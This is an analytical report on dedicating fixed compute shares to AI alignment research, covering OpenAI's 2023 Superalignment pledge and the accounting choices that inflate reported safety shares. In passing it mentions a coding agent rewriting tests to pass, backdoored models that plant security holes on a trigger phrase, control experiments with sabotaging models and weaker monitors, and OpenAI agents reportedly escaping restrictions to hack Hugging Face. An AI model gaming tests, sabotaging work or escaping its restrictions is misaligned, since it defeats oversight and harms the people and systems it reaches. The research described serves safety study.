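# Reserving a Fixed Share of AI Compute for Alignment Research

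## What a compute share is and why anyone would reserve one

In the AI industry, compute means the use of computer chips to train, test and run AI models. A compute share is the compute a developer uses for one purpose over some period, divided by a stated total for the same period. Some researchers, campaigners and companies want AI developers to reserve a share for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to behave as intended and remain under human oversight. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then.

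### Chips and chip-hours

AI models run on chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Many of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), but Google and Amazon also design their own alternatives, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. The basic unit of use is the GPU-hour, or one AI chip used for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours.

Chips differ in speed, so a company that uses several kinds needs a common measure, usually the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The research group Epoch AI calculates it in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's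 fleet at roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the electric power capacity the company had disclosed. One percent of that fleet would equal about 17,000 H100s running continuously.

AI chips do two broad kinds of work, training and inference. Training adjusts the billions of internal numbers that make up a model, a little at a time, until the model does better on its training data. Inference is running the trained model. Customers trigger inference whenever they ask a chatbot something, but companies also do a lot of it in-house to test models, generate training data and run AI agents that write code.

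AI development involves much more than the one giant training run people often picture. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took 9.6 percent of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to work before and around those runs, such as trying out methods at smaller scale.

### The uses that compete

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a standard format in which AI companies would report where their compute goes. Their categories are a convenient map of a lab's competing uses, and they fill them in with an invented company's numbers:

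| Use | What it covers | Share in Dean and Larsen's invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | Training stronger models, experiments on algorithms and data, and the in-house inference that supports them | 64% |
| Serving customers | Running models for outside users, through apps or programming interfaces | 19% |
| Serving customers, then reusing the results | Customer inference that feeds back into training | 2% |
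| Safeguard classifiers | Automated monitors that check for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | Research that does little or nothing to make models more able | 4% |
| Idle | Spare machines, downtime, new racks not yet in use | 7% |

For the economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, three uses are enough: capability research (work that makes models more able), safety research and customers. If their shares are *x*, *s* and *i*, then

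*x* + *s* + *i* = 1,

and a percentage point that moves into safety research has to come out of one of the other two. Gan's starting allocation is 50 percent for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. These are assumptions for a model, as Dean and Larsen's figures are, and no company's accounts.

An AI company's compute is more or less a single pot, if Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is typical. Gan quotes its stock-market filing of October 2026, in which the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. But the same filing warns that Anthropic could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, so the chips are not perfectly interchangeable. Idle capacity also offers less slack than one might hope, because part of it is spares kept for when other machines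 fail and part is hardware that nobody has switched on yet.

### Why there isn't enough

Anthropic told investors that it has consistently had more customer demand than compute to meet it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Even with that demand unmet, under a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic expects future demand to exceed a supply "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

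Money alone doesn't quickly fix a compute shortage. Data centres take years to build, and suppliers now want multi-year contracts with large down payments. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, in Hindustan Times, reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60 percent within a year. It also reports that Anthropic leased more than 300 megawatts of capacity from Elon Musk's SpaceX after the success of its coding tool caused a shortage and frequent outages, even though Musk runs a rival AI company and had publicly criticised Anthropic.

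Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so in any given month a lab's leaders are mostly dividing up capacity ordered a year or more earlier. The total still grows quickly. Gan estimates that Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. At that rate, a team with a steady 5 percent share would have twice as much compute after six months.

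### How leaders divide it

At OpenAI, researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits" before starting a project. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times in early 2026, draws on ten current and former employees. People close to the company said that researchers outside large language models, its main line of work, were often refused compute or given too little to validate their ideas. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data. People close to him said that leadership rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, and he left in January. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reportedly thought the existing approach was more promising. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, disputed the general picture and said that long-term, foundational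 research still received most of the company's compute and investment.

Hindustan Times reports that Google has a formal process for allocating compute, which co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides in favour of projects he thinks are important. For others, seniority doesn't guarantee compute. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI lab DeepMind until August 2026, has reportedly been frustrated at how little compute went to long-term research.

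Much of this comes from unnamed insiders, and people who lose an argument over resources are not neutral about it. The reported quarrels also concern video models, new learning methods and long-range research, so they are at best indirect evidence about alignment teams. They do show that someone senior ranks the projects by their own view of what matters, and that the ranking can change at short notice. A reserved share would exempt alignment research from this ranking, because the company would set aside its compute first and then rank the other projects for what remained.

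### Alignment research and the wider field of safety

People use "safety" and "alignment" loosely, so a promise about one can be mistaken for a promise about the other. Alignment research is about what the model itself is disposed to do. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might quietly rewrite the tests instead. Looking for a training method that prevents this is alignment research.

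Safety work includes alignment research, but also safeguards against misuse, monitoring, tests for dangerous capabilities, and security. For example, building a classifier that blocks requests for help making a biological weapon is safety work but not alignment research, because the threat comes from the user and the underlying model may be perfectly obedient. The classifier also keeps using chips long after the research is over, since it has to check requests for as long as the product is on sale.

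The third term, capability research, is not as distinct from alignment research as the definitions suggest, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may also make it more useful to customers.

### What alignment researchers do with chips

Not all alignment research needs much compute. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund's projects typically receive £50,000 to £1 million each and cover fields such as game theory and computational complexity, where much of the work is done on paper. But OpenAI wrote that some alignment research depends on access to frontier models (the most capable ones) and significant compute, which makes it hard to do outside a large lab.

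One such line of work is building models with deliberate flaws. For example, researchers train a model to insert a security hole into its code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. They then put the model through ordinary safety training to see whether the behavior survives, or ask colleagues who don't know what the flaw is to find it. Because the researchers planted the flaw, they can measure how well a detection method works. A single result proves little, so they repeat the experiment with other flaws and model sizes, and each repetition requires more training.

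Other researchers study what happens inside a model. They record its internal activity while it reads large amounts of text, and may train a second network to break that activity down into patterns a person can recognise. They test their interpretation of a pattern by strengthening or suppressing it, then running the model again to see whether its behaviour changes as expected. Larger models produce larger recordings, so studying them takes more compute.

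Tests of oversight methods use mostly inference. In a typical design, one model does a long task and sometimes attempts sabotage, while a weaker model monitors it and tries to catch the sabotage. Rare failures show up only over many attempts, and each attempt uses chips for both models. If the method works, the company may want to run the monitor on its real systems all the time. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* distinguishes more generally between safety agendas that need large amounts of compute ahead of time, for the science, and those that need it at runtime, for instance to improve the quality of monitoring.

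Finally, AI agents can do the research. An agent that proposes an experiment, writes the code, runs it and interprets the result needs chips for its own thinking as well as for the experiment. Labs already use agents on a large scale. Bloomberg journalist Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported in September 2026 that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. That number covers all of the company's research and engineering, not just alignment. When agents do the research, a team's chip allowance also limits how many researchers it has, which may be why compute matters more to this argument than it once did.

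### The proposal and its four questions

The basic proposal is that an AI developer should commit to using at least a stated fraction of its compute for alignment research over a stated period, and let others check that it has done so.

Some supporters of a reserved share mainly want to protect alignment research from the internal competition for chips. Others want to pace AI development, which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability, and they care at least as much about keeping the reserved chips from capability research. The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals in August 2026, days after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on the tools that pacing would need. The project suggests legal minimum shares for both safety research and serving customers, which would leave only the remainder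 for making models stronger.

The size of a compute share depends on the total it is measured against. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company, non-capabilities research takes 4 percent of all compute. Research and development as a whole takes 68 percent, so non-capabilities research takes nearly 6 percent of research and development compute.

The size of the share also depends on which work counts toward it. If the company also counts its misuse classifiers, it can report 8 percent of all compute without reallocating any. Dean and Larsen use a strict rule under which research that has any positive effect on capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes models safer. A company writing its own definition would have an incentive to make it looser.

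Compute reserved for alignment research has to come from some other use. In Gan's model, if it comes from serving customers, new capabilities arrive on schedule but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their share for now but wait longer for better models.

Outsiders can't observe how a lab divides its chips, so they can't check for themselves whether it keeps to a reserved share. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Anthropic did publish a snapshot of its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), and said it planned to embed outside evaluators who would monitor such figures. Dean and Larsen go further, proposing a public breakdown as often as every two weeks and a third-party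 auditor to verify it.

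## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent and what became of it

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team that would work on getting superintelligent AI systems, meaning systems much smarter than people, to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead the team. They aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, mainly by building an AI that could do alignment research itself.

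OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the pledge twice. In the opening summary, OpenAI introduces the new team and says the company is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which suggests that the team would get the compute. Further down, it promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment and adds that it expects many teams to contribute, which makes it much less clear that the compute was meant for the new team.

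In episode 24 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2023) asked Leike why the figure was 20 percent and not 5 or 80. Leike said it had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but that people could have questioned whether the company would keep to a much larger figure while training frontier models. He thought the pledge was the largest single investment in alignment anyone had made. He also admitted that nobody knew how much compute the work would need, so the team might use much less than 20 percent or have to ask for more.

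### What 20 percent could mean

"Secured to date" limited the pledge to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Leike told both Filan and Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that this included both chips the company could already use and chips on order. It was less clear when the team would receive the compute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a report for Fortune, quotes a source who said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

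The pledge was ambiguous partly because "compute" can mean either machines or time on machines. If OpenAI reserved a fifth of its 2023 machines for all four years, alignment researchers would get four times as much computing as if it reserved a fifth of one year's time on those machines and spread it over the four years.

An invented example shows how much the readings differ. Suppose the 2023 machines do 100 units of computing a year, the chips already on order add 50 units a year from the second year, and OpenAI's total doubles every year, to 200, 400 and then 800 units.

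| Reading of the pledge | Units for alignment, years 1 to 4 | Share of each year's total | Share over all four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 machines, every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 5.3% |
| A fifth of one year's computing, spread evenly | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5%, 2.5%, 1.3%, 0.6% | 1.3% |
| The same amount, mostly in the fourth year | 2, 2, 2, 14 | 2%, 1%, 0.5%, 1.8% | 1.3% |
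| A fifth of all machines owned or on order in 2023 | 20, 30, 30, 30 | 20%, 15%, 7.5%, 3.8% | 7.3% |
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 20, 40, 80, 160 | 20% every year | 20% |

The last row doesn't fit the words "secured to date", but many people understood the promise that way. Even Wiblin, whose interview went into the details, introduced the pledge by saying that OpenAI would give "over 20% of their computational resources" to the project. Alignment research gets 300 units over the four years on that reading, and 20 on the least generous ones.

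OpenAI's compute grew faster than in the example. OpenAI has put its capacity, measured by electric power, at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 7 percent of capacity in 2024 and 2 percent in 2025. These percentages are rough. Counting the chips on order in 2023 would raise them, and accounting for newer chips, which do more computing for the same power, would lower them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power, including hardware improvements, grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, a fifth of the first year's compute would be 5 percent of the total in the second year and 0.3 percent in the fourth.

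One of Wiblin's listeners anticipated this within weeks of the announcement, and asked whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much more than its investment in alignment. Leike thought the pledge should instead be compared with earlier spending on alignment, and said the increase was a lot more than threefold. He was also confident that the company would provide more compute if the team came up with a good plan for using it. Still, the listener's comparison is the relevant one for anyone who worries that alignment research will fall behind capabilities research, since a large increase in alignment spending doesn't help much if capabilities spending grows faster.

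### Refused requests and the end of the team

The Superalignment team lasted about ten months. Kahn's report, which Fortune published on May 21, 2024, relies on six anonymous people familiar with the team's work. All six said the team never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got far less, through the company's ordinary compute budget, which leaders reassessed every quarter.

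Between those reviews, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known inside the company as "flex" compute. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

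The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But one source said the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever's vote, then reinstated him after the staff rebelled. Five sources said the team's access to compute got worse after this. Sutskever, the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over chips, never returned to work. The sixth source said the team had had these problems from the start. If so, even having a co-founder in charge hadn't been enough to secure the promised compute.

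Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. In posts on X that CNN (2024) reported, Leike wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder to do. He also accused the company of letting safety take "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

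Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and writing that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. According to Kahn, they wanted to emphasize testing models under development much more than theories about how to make future ones safe. This disagreement about research priorities may explain some of the refusals, but not why OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its compute to the other approach.

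Kahn's sources may have been unhappy about losing an internal fight, and nobody outside OpenAI can check their figures. But all six agreed on the main point, and Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. Their account doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the literal promise. If the pledge allowed most of the compute to come in the fourth year, the company could have provided little for three years and still kept its promise. The account is much stronger evidence that the pledge gave the team no allocation it could rely on. The team's leaders had to go through the same quarterly budgeting as everyone else, which a reserved share is supposed to prevent.

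### The senators' question and OpenAI's answer

On July 22, 2024, five US senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (US Senate, 2024). They first asked whether the company would honor its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what the real percentage was.

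The senators' version of the pledge was already looser than the original. It omitted "secured to date" and replaced "superintelligence alignment" with "AI safety", which made it easier for OpenAI to say yes.

In a July 31 letter to US lawmakers, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, confirmed that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He described the commitment as at least 20 percent of the computing resources that OpenAI "had secured" by the previous July. He wrote that it had always been meant for safety work across the company, not for one team. His answer on this point did not say how much compute had been used so far or give a schedule for the rest.

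Altman made the same argument on X the next day. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reproduces his post, in which he wrote that the company had committed "at least 20% of the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company". The article's own summary gives the figure as "up to 20%", which would make the promise a maximum instead of a minimum.

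Critics accused OpenAI of changing its promise. One called the reply gaslighting because, as far as he knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood the compute to be for the Superalignment team. He later conceded that the body of the announcement had assigned the compute to the problem, not the team. But he maintained that OpenAI had violated the spirit of its commitment by denying the team compute with no plan for when it would get some.

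OpenAI has a good case that the compute was not meant only for Leike's team. The company wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. Long before there was any dispute, Leike also told Wiblin that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team". He imagined that his researchers might develop a method and another team with more experience of running things at scale might then use a lot of the compute to apply it.

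The company's case is much weaker on what the compute was for. In 2023 OpenAI pledged it for aligning superintelligence, and described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer. Altman's phrase "safety efforts across the entire company" covers both kinds of work. Leike told Filan that the practical work of aligning OpenAI's products had spread to many other teams and probably involved more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. His own team had about 20. If all that product work counts towards the 20 percent, OpenAI could have met a large part of its promise by continuing what it was already doing.

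Altman's post also left out the word "secured", which made it sound as if OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute, including any it might buy later. Kwon's letter limited the promise to compute already secured. Within two days, the company had described the same promise in two ways, one of which could mean many times more compute than the other.

### The report of a 1 to 2 percent share

Almost two years later, a New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found that the Superalignment team had received only around 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the investigation drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever.

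The figure of 1 to 2 percent supports what Kahn's sources had said, whether it is a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or of what it had later. If the total had doubled in the meantime, 1 to 2 percent of the new total would equal 2 to 4 percent of the old one, still far below the 20 percent pledged.

Older chips could make the real share smaller still. If the team had 2 percent of the company's chips, but each ran at a third of the average speed, it would have had about 0.7 percent of the company's computing power, measured in H100-equivalents.

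Under the slowest schedule that Kahn's source described, the team would have received the same 1 to 2 percent in the early years, so this figure doesn't prove a literal breach either. But OpenAI dissolved the team in its first year, so the team could never receive the larger amount due in year four. To keep the original promise, the company would have had to give nearly all of the compute to other people working on superintelligence alignment.

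OpenAI's comments to the New Yorker gave little indication that it had. Altman said that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", though the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, the effort to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Tech Brew reports that a company representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." One representative's offhand remark is weak evidence about a whole research programme. Altman's phrase is stronger evidence, because "safety-adjacent" is even broader than the wording he used in 2024.

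### What the pledge left undefined

Much of the dispute comes from things that OpenAI could have settled in a page or two in 2023.

| Element | What OpenAI specified | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Compute secured by July 2023, including orders | How much that was, and how to compare old chips with new ones |
| Period | Four years | How much was due each year |
| Recipient | Many teams, with Superalignment as the main research bet | How much Superalignment itself could count on |
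| Eligible work | Superintelligence alignment | Which projects qualified, and who decided |
| Reporting | Nothing about compute | Who would receive figures, and how often |
| Remedy | Nothing | What would happen if the company fell short |

Without reporting, the public had to rely on insiders, who had good reasons to keep quiet. Kahn writes that departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back equity they had earned if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never done this and was changing the paperwork, and Kwon told the senators that the company would not enforce non-disparagement terms unless they were mutual. Even so, Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity, some because they feared for their jobs or equity.

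Leike told Filan that if the team failed to solve the problem in four years, it would have to tell the public. OpenAI made no similar commitment about the compute. When its leaders turned down a request, the team could only ask the same people again or give up, and Leike eventually quit. The four years run until July 2027. On the most lenient reading of the pledge, OpenAI still had about seven months in December 2026 to deliver most of what it had promised, and the pledge did not require it to show anyone that it had done so.

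## How a share is calculated, and what labs say they spend

OpenAI never published the arithmetic behind its 20 percent, although the arithmetic itself is simple. The safety work goes on the top of a fraction and the stated total on the bottom. If a job runs for *h* chip-hours on chips with a conversion rate of *w*, then

share = (sum of *h* × *w* over the safety jobs) ÷ (sum of *h* × *w* over every job in the total).

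The conversion rate, *w*, makes hours on different chips comparable. If a company has only one kind of chip, *w* is 1 and the share is safety hours divided by total hours.

Calculating a share requires deciding what unit to use, which jobs to count in the numerator and the denominator, and what period to measure. A lab can nearly triple its reported share by changing these choices, without giving its safety researchers more chips.

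### Hours, converted chips and dollars

Dean and Larsen want each company to keep a database of every job it runs, with the chip type and GPU-hours for each. They would weight the hours by chip quality, for instance by converting them to H100-equivalents. Company accounts measure compute in money rather than GPU-hours.

The three units can give quite different answers. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 H100s and 1,000 newer chips that each do 2.3 times as much computation as an H100, which is Epoch AI's figure for Google's TPUv7. The safety team has 100 of the H100s. An hour costs $2 on an H100 and $4 on a newer chip. These prices are invented to keep the example simple.

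| Unit | Safety team, per hour | Whole lab, per hour | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 100 | 2,000 | 5.0% |
| H100-equivalent hours | 100 | 3,300 | 3.0% |
| Dollars | $200 | $6,000 | 3.3% |
| Dollars, after the H100 price rises 60 percent | $320 | $7,200 | 4.4% |

The team has the same 100 chips in every row. Counting raw chip-hours is most favorable to a company that gives its safety researchers the oldest machines, as OpenAI reportedly did with the Superalignment team.

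A share measured in dollars changes with chip prices. In the example, a 60 percent rise in the price of an H100, like the recent one, raises the team's share by a third, though the team can do no more research than before. Two labs with identical chips could also report different shares because one signed its contracts earlier.

Converted chips are the best of these units for measuring how much research a team can do, but the conversion rate depends on which aspect of performance one chooses to compare. Epoch AI counts an Nvidia H200 as one H100 because both have the same peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic. But the H200 moves data in and out of memory about 1.4 times as fast, and running a large model often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. An H200 might therefore be worth one H100 for some jobs and about 1.4 for others. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion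 rates so that readers can redo the calculation with different ones.

### What goes in the total

Dean and Larsen describe a hypothetical lab that uses 64 percent of its compute for capability R&D, 19 percent for customers, 4 percent for other R&D and 4 percent for misuse classifiers, while 7 percent sits idle. Another 2 percent is customer use that feeds back into training. Their caption includes this 2 percent in the 19 percent for customers, but the figures add up to 100 only if it is separate. They count it as capability compute, which brings the capability total to 66 percent.

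If "other R&D" is all safety research, the lab could truthfully report any of these shares:

| Total | Safety research only | Safety research and misuse classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| All compute except idle machines | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| R&D compute | 5.9% | 11.1% |

The last figure counts the classifiers' compute in both the safety work and the total, which gives 8 divided by 72, or 11.1 percent. Adding it only to the safety work would give 8 divided by 68, or 11.8 percent, which is wrong because the total would then leave out compute that was counted as safety work.

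The R&D total is the better denominator for judging how a lab balances safety against capability, because a share of all compute also depends on how many customers the lab has. If customer use doubled in the invented lab and all else stayed the same, safety research would fall from 4 to 3.3 percent of all compute but remain 5.9 percent of R&D. But people can disagree about what counts as R&D. Including the customer use that feeds back into training lowers the share to 5.7 percent.

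"Other R&D" may not all be safety research, either, since some product development might also do little to make models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition that would let companies exclude both narrow product development and narrow safety work from the capabilities total. That makes sense if the goal is to slow capabilities research. But a company that reports "non-capabilities R&D" under such a definition gives only an upper limit on its safety research, and the true figure could be much lower.

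The total also has to include all the machines a lab uses, whether it owns or rents them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. Some labs rent most of their chips, so a share based only on owned machines could leave out most of what they run. If the invented lab left out a rented data centre that provided 20 percent of its compute and did only capability research, its safety share would rise from 4 to 5 percent of the compute it reported. This is one reason Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors need to verify how much compute a company has as well as how the company uses it.

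Some AI laws apply only to models that took more than a certain amount of money or compute to develop. Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in the accounting create loopholes in these laws. They propose seven principles for accounting standards, partly to make the rules harder to game and partly to avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks. Safety shares need similar standards, but a company would usually want its safety figure to look large and its development compute to look small.

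### Weeks, years and fixed stocks

Labs don't use compute evenly through the year. Suppose a safety team normally gets 10 percent of R&D compute, but a large training run reduces its share to 4 percent for ten weeks. If total R&D compute is the same every week, the team's share for the year is 8.8 percent. A company could overstate that share, or a critic understate it, by citing a single week.

Regular short reports make it harder for a lab to pick a flattering week. Dean and Larsen suggest reporting every two weeks, which would show a squeeze on the alignment team's compute as it happened. A single yearly figure would hide the squeeze, though it is the better guide to how much research the team could do overall.

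Growth in a lab's total compute complicates a yearly share. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute from January to June and 200 from July to December, and its safety team gets 10 units in each half. The team's share falls from 10 percent to 5 percent, and its share for the year is 20 units out of 300, or 6.7 percent. Averaging the two half-year shares gives 7.5 percent, which is too high because it weights both halves equally even though the lab used twice as much compute in the second.

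A company can also base the share on its total compute at a single date, as OpenAI did in its 2023 pledge, but then the amount reserved becomes a smaller share of current compute as the company grows.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of its own AI development that included the clearest figure from any large lab for the share spent on safety. It estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI R&D between July 13 and July 20. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as examples of safety work. Anthropic's estimate is almost the same as the 5.9 percent of R&D in the hypothetical lab that Dean and Larsen described two months later.

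According to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic called its estimate conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. This rule is stricter than counting everything that helps with safety. But work that helps safety a lot and capability a little would presumably still count as safety work, while Dean and Larsen would count it as capability research.

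A lab's safety share could depend heavily on which rule is used. Suppose 3 percent of a lab's R&D compute goes to pure safety research, 3 percent to work that mainly helps safety but also makes models somewhat more capable, and 4 percent to work that helps both equally. The lab's safety share would be 6 percent under Anthropic's rule, 3 percent under Dean and Larsen's, and 10 percent if it counted everything useful for safety. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of its research falls into each group, so these numbers only illustrate the range.

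Anthropic's figures also cover only one week, and may have been higher or lower in other weeks of the same summer, depending on which training runs were under way. Anthropic described them as a snapshot and wrote that it would expect them to shift if labs coordinated on slowing development.

The 6 percent is a share of compute, so it doesn't measure how much of Anthropic's research effort goes to safety. According to Infobae, the company cautioned that safety research often needs less compute than training large frontier models. Researchers who work on paper or with small models add almost nothing to a compute share. A lab could therefore have 20 percent of its researchers working on safety and still report that it uses 6 percent of its compute for it. The share also doesn't show whether those researchers could use more compute.

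Anthropic gave a second figure, 12 percent, which the press reported in conflicting ways. Reuters (Soni) and Infobae both write that 12 percent of the compute for AI-led research went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-led research used 12 percent of all R&D compute. The first version is more likely, since two separate reports agree on it.

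If so, the safety share of AI-led research was about twice that of Anthropic's research overall. For example, if AI-led projects used a quarter of R&D compute, they would have contributed 3 of the 6 percentage points, and the other three quarters would have contributed the remaining 3, a safety share of only 4 percent. AI-led projects can't have used more than half of the compute, because they alone would then have contributed more than 6 points. One possible reason for the gap is that people still lead large training runs, which use a great deal of compute and are mostly capability work.

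Ghaffary merged the two numbers, writing that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's "computing resources" went toward "safety monitoring". His wording expands the total from R&D compute to all compute, and narrows the safety work from a mixture of research projects to watching AI systems for bad behaviour. Anthropic's figure may not even include monitoring. Soni reports that the company screens every action its research agents take, which came to more than a billion decisions in August. This screening must use some compute, but Infobae doesn't list it among its examples of safety work.

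### The 5 to 10 percent that OpenAI moved

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the company's most recent figure in an interview with MIT Technology Review at the end of September 2026. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he said that OpenAI had shifted between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training toward safety work, including monitoring. He was defending the company's response to a serious security failure during tests in May and June, when its AI agents escaped their restrictions and hacked into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company.

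Chen's figure is the size of an increase, so it doesn't give the new share unless we know the old one. If safety work had 2 percent of OpenAI's compute before, it would now have between 7 and 12 percent, and if it had 8 percent before, between 13 and 18 percent.

The base of the 5 to 10 percent is also a little unclear. "Of its computing resources" most naturally means all of the company's compute, but Chen was talking about compute taken from training and could have meant 5 to 10 percent of training compute. For a company that used 60 percent of its compute for training, that would be only 3 to 6 percent of all its compute.

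Monitoring may account for much of the increase. In a statement quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi, OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. If that inference used a quarter of the company's compute, monitoring would use 5 percent, the low end of Chen's range. If it used half, monitoring would use 10 percent. Alignment researchers might then have received little or no extra compute. Sam Altman did say in August that OpenAI had moved compute to both alignment research and monitoring, but he gave no numbers for either.

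OpenAI had also paused the training of its latest models shortly before the interview was published, which could distort any share it calculated at the time. Suppose Dean and Larsen's invented lab stopped a training run that used 20 percent of its compute and left those machines idle. Its safety research would rise from 5.9 to 8.3 percent of R&D compute in use, even though the safety team had the same chips as before. A pause may well be good for safety, but the higher share wouldn't mean more alignment research was getting done.

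Chen was answering questions about whether his company took safety seriously, so he had a reason to choose a figure that sounded good. Still, moving 5 percent of a large lab's compute out of training is expensive. His claim is much better evidence of OpenAI's priorities after the hack than of how much compute its alignment researchers have.

### What Anthropic's accounts add

Company accounts are another source for the total. According to Gan, one frontier lab's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan's introduction doesn't name the lab, but it is evidently Anthropic, whose securities filing the paper quotes. The figure fits with Tom's Hardware's report that under a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year went to serving customers.

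The 73 percent covers everything except paying customers, so besides research it may include people who use Claude for free and employees who use it for ordinary office work. The figures also don't separate safety research from capability research.

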